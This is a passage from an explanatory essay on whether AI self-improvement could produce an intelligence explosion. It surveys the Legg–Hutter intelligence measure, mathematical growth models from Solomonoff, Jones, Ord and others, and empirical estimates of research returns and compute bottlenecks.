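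The Legg–Hutter score could hide even larger differences. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises it for favouring agents that do well in simple environments. A single environment with a complexity of 100 bits counts for less than one part in 10³⁰ of the total. Two agents could therefore have almost identical scores even if one did far better in an environment as complex as the real world. A score close to the maximum would be poor evidence that an agent has little room to improve.

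### Weaknesses of the measure

A more basic problem is that the score depends on the reference machine. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing the machine changes an environment's complexity by no more than the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter expected this length to be small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the score, so a 20-bit translator could change that weight by a factor of about a million.

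Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing", they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but never gives reward again once the agent breaks it. If the reference machine describes this environment with a very short program, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. An AIXI designed for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

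The maximum still holds, because no score exceeds 1 on any machine. But the proof makes it unclear how far humans are from that maximum. Hutter assumes that a computer could in principle simulate a human being. If so, then for any given person there is a reference machine that puts them near the top of the scale. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found an agreed way to pick out the natural ones, and they describe one serious attempt that failed.

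AIXI's other well-known weakness is that no computer can run it, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. But Leike and Hutter also proved that ordinary programs can come as close to the maximum as one likes, for example by using a table of AIXI's choices for the early steps, which bring most of the reward. The practical obstacle is the table's size. If ten different things could happen at each step, a table covering the first hundred steps would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

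Genewein and colleagues likewise note that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence. This is a reason to doubt that brute force could cause an intelligence explosion, but we can infer little from it about better algorithms. The theory shows that intelligence has a maximum and that machines can approach it, but not how quickly they could do so.

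### Intelligence as a property of groups

Hutter's measure gives each agent a single number. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject this approach. They consider intelligence "high-dimensional and relational", and see human intelligence as a property of groups more than of individuals. They think the idea of a single machine mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong.

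Evans and colleagues argue mainly from history. They describe several earlier "intelligence explosions", none of which came from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and writing and bureaucracy allowed institutions to plan beyond a human lifetime. A scribe who kept grain accounts in ancient Sumer didn't understand what the whole system did for the economy. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and to resemble the growth of a city.

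They also cite their own experiments on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. The reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 resembled a debate, with questions and corrections from different points of view. When they strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. Nobody had trained the models to debate, but the pattern became stronger in training that rewarded only correct answers.

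These experiments support the claim that good reasoning resembles a discussion, but they don't show that intelligence needs many separate minds. They might even suggest that it doesn't, since a single model produced the whole debate. The historical argument is also limited, because human brains could not redesign themselves, so groups were almost the only way for human intelligence to grow. An AI system's designers can improve both the system itself and the way it works with others.

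Hutter disagrees with Evans and colleagues less than it appears. His default scenario is also a society of interacting agents, and he doubted only that adding agents is enough to make a society more intelligent. Evans and colleagues emphasise how groups organise themselves, through specialisation, hierarchy and structured disagreement. Both could be right if a million copies of a model can achieve a great deal, but only when they are well organised.

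A society of machines could surpass humans as quickly as a single machine could, so the social view changes what an intelligence explosion would look like more than how likely it is. When Evans and colleagues write that the explosion "is already here", they mean that AI agents and people have begun to form new kinds of groups. This is closer to the loose sense of "singularity" than to a rapid rise far beyond the human level.

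In 2012 Hutter suggested that competition for computing power might eventually produce a society of agents close to AIXI, and that mathematicians could study such a society in advance. But AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI, so it can't consider that it might share its world with another AIXI. It also treats its own decisions as outside the world. Hutter has since helped to extend his theory to groups.

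*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Hutter and Agüera y Arcas, describes idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choices as evidence of what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Under standard game theory, betrayal is therefore the rational choice even against an exact copy of oneself. The new agents cooperate with a copy because they expect it to choose as they do. This repairs a gap in the theory, but it doesn't show how intelligent a society of such agents could become.

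### Hutter's position in 2026

Genewein and colleagues give the fullest recent statement of a position Hutter has endorsed, though he shares it with thirteen co-authors, including Legg. They use the Legg–Hutter measure only as a guide. They define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. One such group would be tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. This definition avoids the problem of scale because it only requires judging whether the system or the group does better.

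The report expresses more confidence than Hutter did in 2012 that machines can far surpass people. It calls a plateau at or near the human level unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, mostly because AI systems have practical advantages that grow with computing power. They can read several books in seconds and copy themselves exactly, including everything they have learned, and identical copies can directly share what they learn.

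Genewein and colleagues are more cautious about how fast this would happen. They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and expect obstacles to bend the curve into an S long before anything becomes infinite, but they do not know when those obstacles would take effect. They think self-improvement could lead to an explosion, fade out fairly quickly or do anything in between. They estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together have the same effect as multiplying computing power by about ten every year. They think it is impossible to say for certain whether capabilities then grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between.

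## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Good and Chalmers described self-improvement in words. A mathematical model of it must also specify how much each improvement contributes to the next, and whether growth explodes depends almost entirely on that.

### Solomonoff's doubling argument

Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI programs then take over their work. The programs run on the computers they improve. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes only one year. The third takes six months, and so on:

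2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so this model has a mathematical singularity.

Ord gives the argument in this form, but it goes back to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined AI programs joining the world's computer scientists. The price of computing power was then halving about every four years. He assumed that it would halve every two years once the artificial computer scientists matched the human ones, and cheaper computing would in turn pay for more artificial computer scientists. He used two equations:

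dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the whole community, with c = 1 for the humans alone. x is computing power per dollar, which also starts at 1, and R is yearly spending. The second equation makes the percentage growth of x proportional to the number of researchers. With the constant 0.173, x doubles every four years when c = 1.

If R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have. In the model, the research community then becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of the money this takes only 11 years, and with a hundredth only 21, because falling prices make up for most of the difference.

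Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million by 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year, his equations would reach infinity in about eleven years. He didn't take this literally, because an infinity in science usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold before that point. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had always required new technologies. For those not yet discovered, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

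### What the exponent decides

In the calculation, doubling the speed of computers also doubles the percentage by which they improve each year, so p = 2 in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p. Working out how long A takes to reach each level shows the effect of other values of p.

A small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^p). Adding up these times from a starting level of 1 gives, for any p other than 1:

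t = (1 − A^(1−p)) / (k(p − 1))

With p = 2 and k = 0.1, this becomes t = 10(1 − 1/A). Since 1/A is always positive, A reaches every finite level in less than ten years, and it becomes infinite at year 10. Solving for A gives A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), the formula for the hyperbolic column in the first section's table.

The formula also shows that each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The next table keeps k at 0.1.

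| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years until A = 1,000 | Years until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 9,990 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 612 | never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 99.5 | never |
| 1 | the same | 69.1 | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 49.9 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 19.4 | 20 |
| 2 | half | 9.99 | 10 |

If p is below 1, growth continues forever but its percentage rate falls, whereas if p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and infinitely many fit into a finite time. This boundary is mathematically sharp, but it matters less in practice than it appears to. A thousandfold rise takes about 100 years at p = 0.9 and 50 years at p = 1.1. Whether AI will far surpass people within a decade depends on k and on how far p is from 1 at least as much as on which side of 1 it is.

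### Jones's model of innovation

The growth equation doesn't explain where p comes from. Most recent work on AI derives it from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are.
- λ (lambda) measures crowding. It is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed of progress.
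- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays constant, technology grows more slowly than exponentially, because the exponent of A is below 1. Technology has nevertheless grown exponentially for a long time, which Jones explained by exponential growth in the number of researchers. The percentage growth of A stays constant only if extra researchers exactly offset the rising difficulty. This happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers.

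This ratio is the returns to research effort, *r*. If r = 1.5, each doubling of research effort leads to one and a half doublings of technology. Economists can therefore estimate r from past growth rates without measuring λ and β separately.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of compute can do, and let C be the amount of compute. The effective number of researchers is then L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

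dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the growth equation again with p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is when r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which makes research 2^λ times as fast, but the next doubling requires 2^β times as much work. Progress speeds up if research speed grows by a larger factor than the work required.

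This model fits both cases in the earlier discussion of Thorstad's fishing pond, where research output doubled whenever ability did, so λ was 1. If each doubling of ability needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, r is about 1.7 and progress accelerates. If each needs three times as much, r is about 0.6 and progress slows down.

The value of r shows whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. For example, r is 1.2 both when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1. Yet if the first doubling takes a year, A becomes infinite after about 15 years in the first case and 73 in the second, because doubling times shrink more slowly when λ and β are both small.

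Ord points out that, because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. Each AI researcher could be no more intelligent than before. He treats the model as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that helped more.

### Growth that never reaches infinity

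Nothing guarantees that the speed of progress depends on a fixed power of A. Ord therefore replaces kA^p with any function f(A) that stays positive. Adding up the time for each small gain, as before, gives the time A takes to rise from its starting level A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, there is a mathematical singularity at t*. If it is infinite, A never becomes infinite, though it may still grow faster than any exponential.

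Ord's example from the first section, f(A) = A log A, does this. From a starting level of 2, A passes a number with a million zeros after about 15 units of time, but it never becomes infinite. A small change to f, to A(log A)², would make A infinite after 1.44 units of time from the same starting level.

Growth of the form A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord worked this out before discovering that Kurzweil had proposed the same form in 2003. But f(A) would have to lie in a very small range to produce such growth, and a little crowding or a few harder problems could easily push it out of that range. Ord thinks that on these grounds alone, the possibility would be little more than an interesting footnote.

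### Generation time

It becomes much more important once one also drops the assumption, built into all the equations so far, that every small gain in A immediately speeds up the next. Real AI systems can't help with research until someone has trained and deployed them. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*.

Suppose A starts at 2, each generation takes a year, and each adds A² to A. The values after one, two, three and four years are 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Under the continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after six months, before the discrete version produces its first successor.

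If the generation time is fixed, a mathematical singularity is impossible however fast the gains grow. Only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Ord proves a general theorem about such step-by-step growth. A mathematical singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

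- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the gains add up without limit.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for narrowly failing the other, as one of Ord's examples shows. Each generation multiplies A by 2^A, and the nth generation takes 1/n of a year. If A starts at 2, the next values are 8 and 2,048, and the third generation reaches a 620-digit number in less than two years. But the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

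In the other example, the nth generation adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 years. The times add up to about 101 years, while the gains add up without limit, so A becomes infinite at that point. Halfway through that time, however, after about 10³⁰ generations, A has risen by only about 70. The process without a mathematical singularity is far more explosive. A proof that AI capabilities will never become infinite would therefore be very little evidence against a technological singularity.

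The doubling time of A can mislead, because it can fall towards zero without leading to a singularity. This can happen when each generation improves on the last by a larger percentage while the generation time stays the same. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to almost nothing. An AI agent can already rewrite its own *scaffold*, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks, in seconds, but the improvements soon run out if the model itself never changes. Better methods of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, take months to develop and use. A replacement for today's most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades. AI might greatly shorten all of these times, but each probably has some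 minimum. So once feedback takes time, Ord expects that super-exponential growth, if it happens at all, will normally have no mathematical singularity.

### How an explosion might end

A minimum generation time would also change the shape of an explosion. Ord describes four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the familiar rate.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work, and the generation time falls. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential.
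3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches some upper limit, and growth levels off.

For example, suppose the first generation takes a year, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and each makes AI 20% more capable. If this continued forever, AI would become infinitely capable after ten years. But if no generation can take less than a month, AI is about 80 times as capable after 9.2 years. From then on it improves by 20% a month, or about ninefold a year, until it nears a ceiling.

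The ceiling on an intelligence explosion could be well below the highest possible intelligence. Even the best silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural networks far short of the best possible algorithms. Training data may also lack information about some skills, especially those that people rarely put into words. Two explosions that began differently could therefore end at different levels.

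Ord's third phase depends on each generation improving AI by a constant percentage. If each instead added a constant amount, growth would become linear once the generation time stopped falling. His phases are a plausible scenario rather than a result of the theorem, but they show that an explosion could slow down twice, first because generations can't get any shorter and later because AI can't get much better.

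### What measurements can't settle

Suppose a company's AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. In the simple growth equation, a rising percentage means that p is above 1 and that capability will become infinite in a finite time. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the AI becomes about 300 times as capable within a year, and its capability never becomes infinite.

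Whether the integral for t* is finite depends on f(A) at every level AI has yet to reach, but researchers can only measure f(A) at the levels AI has already passed. Weak growth over one range can give way to strong growth later, or the reverse. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f(A), local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and a p below 1 as some evidence against it.

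Cunningham and colleagues argue that early measurements could mislead because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress might accelerate sharply at first, but even if that process came to need no compute, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a *growth spurt*. They expect early gains to be largest where changes can be tested with few resources, such as making existing software run faster, and smaller in designing new kinds of model.

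The problem is less severe for a technological singularity than for a mathematical one. A rise far beyond the human level requires only a limited number of doublings, so the behavior of f(A) at vastly higher levels doesn't matter. But even the next few doublings lie outside the range of the data, and measurements of AI capability are rough. If the measured value of p is close to 1, we can't infer much from it about what comes next.

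### Three feedback loops

The models discussed so far hold compute constant, so AI can improve only software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two feedback loops that run through hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which future AI systems run on. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and produce the machinery and raw materials these require.

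| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Making a large stock of new chips, many months | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Building factories, years | 80% | 10⁵ times |

*Effective compute* is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The last column estimates how far it could grow before nearing physical limits. Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. For software, they assume that the first AI to match the best humans will need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore provide five of the twelve factors of ten, and they guess that exceeding it could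 provide the other seven.

They consider the slowest loop the most likely to accelerate. Research gets harder as people find the easy ideas, but copying robots doesn't. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is already about 1 if raw materials don't run short. Any improvement in the robots' design would then push r above 1. The software loop lacks this advantage, but its delays are much shorter and AI will probably automate it first, since it runs entirely on computers that AI companies already control.

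The three loops could therefore produce very different histories. In one that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down, and further AI progress depends on better and more numerous chips. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds much quicker ways to design chips and build factories. In a third, there is no software explosion, and progress starts at about the speed of the early 2020s but eventually becomes extremely fast because the physical limits are so far away.

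They consider it conceivable that effective compute could, as a theoretical maximum, double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. One of their reasons is that a population of fruit flies can roughly double in a day under ideal conditions, and every new fly has a brain. They admit that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can. The comparison shows that very fast copying of some kind of computer is physically possible, but not that factories could ever copy useful ones at that speed.

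### How linked loops can accelerate together

Two loops can accelerate together even if neither does so alone. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. Software progress would gradually slow down if compute stayed constant, and so would chip progress if software stayed the same. But AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by compute, so each doubling of research effort in both fields brings 0.7 doublings of efficiency and 0.5 doublings of compute, or 1.2 doublings of AI labour. Because AI labour more than doubles each time research effort doubles, progress speeds up.

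For this reason, Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. The combined process requires new chips, which take time to make, so it would start more slowly than an explosion through software alone.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for super-exponential growth in the general case, a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Their model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research. Cunningham and colleagues explain the condition using a table of how strongly each input, such as software, chips or data, speeds up the growth of each of the others. Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, which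 measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

The economic loop alone could in principle accelerate progress, even if nobody found a better algorithm, if better AI earned enough to pay for the chips and data needed to make AI better still. So an estimate of r below 1 for software would be evidence against an explosion on existing chips, but not against a slower one that involved the rest of the economy.

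### What the models assume

Most of these models describe AI with a single number, A. Jones's equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Few people would accept this, yet the usual model of a software explosion makes the same assumption about copies of an AI system.

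Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research AI does with a given amount of compute on the tasks it can do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Humans have to do the rest, and plentiful work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. An explosion then requires both of the following:

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

A 1% rise in A increases efficiency by η (eta) percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ (mu) percent. The number σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can replace another. The second condition is new, but the first is just r > 1 when η = 1.

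If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would increase total research only about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. Making AI more efficient therefore eventually stops increasing research unless AI can also do more of the tasks. Being able to do more tasks isn't enough by itself either, because a fixed stock of chips would have to be divided among more and more of them.

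This model also doesn't require full automation, unlike the replacement of L by CA. The share of tasks that AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it, and an explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough. So we can't rule out an explosion just because people still do some of the research.

Even a model that separates efficiency from capability may not describe the abilities people care about most. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate while the broad ones lag, for instance because companies lack good training data for the broad ones. This is an economic version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, in which G explodes but H grows little.

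The exponents may not stay constant either. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to a constant λ because it implies that a company could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. But no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, make them and test them, usually several times over. AI research has similar limits, because each step of a training run depends on the steps before it, and a million AI researchers would still have to avoid repeating one another's work.

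Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which better tools can raise. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results still hold. If it rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers but faster than AI technology improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In this model, an explosion on existing chips still requires r above 1, but that condition is no longer sufficient.

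Solomonoff had the opposite intuition about crowding. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that a machine with *n* times the capacity would be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share ideas far better than people can by talking. This would make λ greater than 1. Current AI agents fit neither view perfectly. Copies of an agent can share code and records of experiments immediately, but they also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

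Trammell proposes an experiment that could help settle this. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. They could then see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much larger it can get with better coordination tools.

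## Estimates of whether AI research yields enough to accelerate itself

In the standard model of innovation, fully automated AI research accelerates if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. Economists can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Estimates for AI software are both above and below 1.

### How much more effort other fields needed

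The best-known evidence on research effort comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the source of Thorstad's figures on semiconductors. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If 10,000 researchers once produced growth of 5% a year and the same growth now takes 20,000, research productivity has halved. They found steep declines in every case they examined, across a range of industries, products and firms. The eighteen-fold drop in semiconductors equals a decline of about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

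These figures imply an r above 1, even though they seem to count against an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5.

Chips don't do their own research, so an r of 5 did not make chip progress explode. That figure would also be lower for labour alone because, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as people.

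### Estimates of r for AI software

In March 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued that automated AI research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, Ho and Whitfill published new estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and warned that the debate rested on weak data.

Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured progress using existing estimates of how quickly each field had reduced the compute needed for a given performance. For effort, they counted the papers published each year, on the theory that more productive researchers write more papers.

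The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. The 90% credible interval, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Both include values above and below 1, so research in those fields could either speed itself up or slow down after automation.

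The intervals also leave out some sources of error. Language models rely on ideas from other fields, such as a method from computer vision for connecting a network's layers, so a count of language papers omits relevant research. Ho and Whitfill also had only one average growth rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

They therefore also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute. From 2022 to 2025, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill weighted compute at about two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending. As continuous growth rates, their figures give:

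r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

So measuring research effort by papers gives an r of 1.9 for language models, while measuring it by OpenAI's inputs gives an r slightly below 1. The second estimate is probably biased downward because it leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also learned from and which grew more slowly than the company did. Still, the choice of measure alone is enough to move r across the threshold.

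### From r to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues turned the estimates based on papers into a timetable. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. They assumed full automation and no bottlenecks in compute or data, in which case the percentage growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only about 76% as long.
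2. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A must double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency.
4. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. But progress reaches this speed only at the end. Nine doublings at today's pace would take about 40 months, so progress over the full 17 months averages about 2.4 times as fast as now.

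A λ of 1.40 is odd, because the model normally assumes λ is at most 1. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they duplicated no work and made one another more productive. Solomonoff expected this of machines, but these data describe people. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately. If software and effort both grow at steady rates, many pairs of values fit the data equally well, so little more than the ratio of λ to β can be estimated.

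That may be enough to estimate r, but not to determine the timetable. The table holds r at 1.39, as in the calculation, and varies λ.

| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times faster | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.72 | 23 months | about 3,900-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 44 months | about 15 million-fold |

With λ at its usual maximum of 1, the tenfold speed-up arrives only six months later. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, it takes almost four years and uses up more than half of the twelve factors of ten that Davidson and colleagues guessed were available. The 17-month calculation therefore fairly illustrates what r above 1 could mean, but it is closer to the fast end of the range than the middle.

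It is also somewhat unclear what A measures. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one needs to run, whereas the estimates of r use the compute needed for training. More efficient training gives a company a more capable system rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, but admit that this is questionable.

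### Can labour replace compute?

In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers rises enormously while the stock of chips stays about the same. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so they might have to wait to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

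They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies that want to keep costs down use about σ% more compute per researcher. The condition for an explosion depends on σ:

| σ | What it means | Condition for a software explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Labour can replace compute | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Labour can partly replace compute | r times labour's share of research above 1 |
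| Below 1 | Compute eventually limits research | Ideas get easier to find (β below 0) |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. The condition in the middle case is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill note that if compute accounts for two-thirds of research and labour for one-third, all their estimates fall below 1. The highest drops from 1.9 to about 0.6.

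To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu compared wages, compute prices, staff numbers and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. When they treated compute as the input to research, they estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that labour can easily replace compute. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

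The results differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run becomes ten times larger, an experiment of that size costs five times as much as before. Over the period, companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute. If the input is compute, that share grew as the input became cheaper, which happens when one input can replace another, but if the input is large experiments, the share grew as the input became more expensive, which happens when buyers can't manage without it.

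Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" because this assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. In the first estimate, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

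Whether AI research can accelerate itself depends heavily on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If they can learn as much from a run that uses a thousandth of the compute, they can do a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size run would use. This is a one-time gain, and in Whitfill and Wu's model compute becomes a bottleneck again unless researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs. More efficient software doesn't remove the bottleneck by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and frontier models in the same proportion.

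A compute bottleneck might still allow a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster when σ is about 0.83. If labour and compute start with equal weight, the same formula gives a limit of only twofold when σ is 0.5. Only the thirtyfold speed-up would compress years of progress into months. So even good evidence that σ is below 1 wouldn't settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because it matters how far below 1 it is.

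### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues consider the whole feedback loop at once, asking whether the extra research from a slightly better AI improves the next AI by at least as much. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. One point is a small step, such as the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

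The loop has three links:

- *From research effort to algorithmic efficiency.* Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. Research effort that is 15% higher then brings about 15% more efficiency.
- *From efficiency to capability.* In past models, each doubling of training compute added about 4.5 points. If efficiency has the same effect as compute, 15% more of it adds about one point.
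- *From capability to research effort.* Nobody has measured this link well.

The loop therefore sustains its own acceleration if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic for a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold to reach 15% per point.

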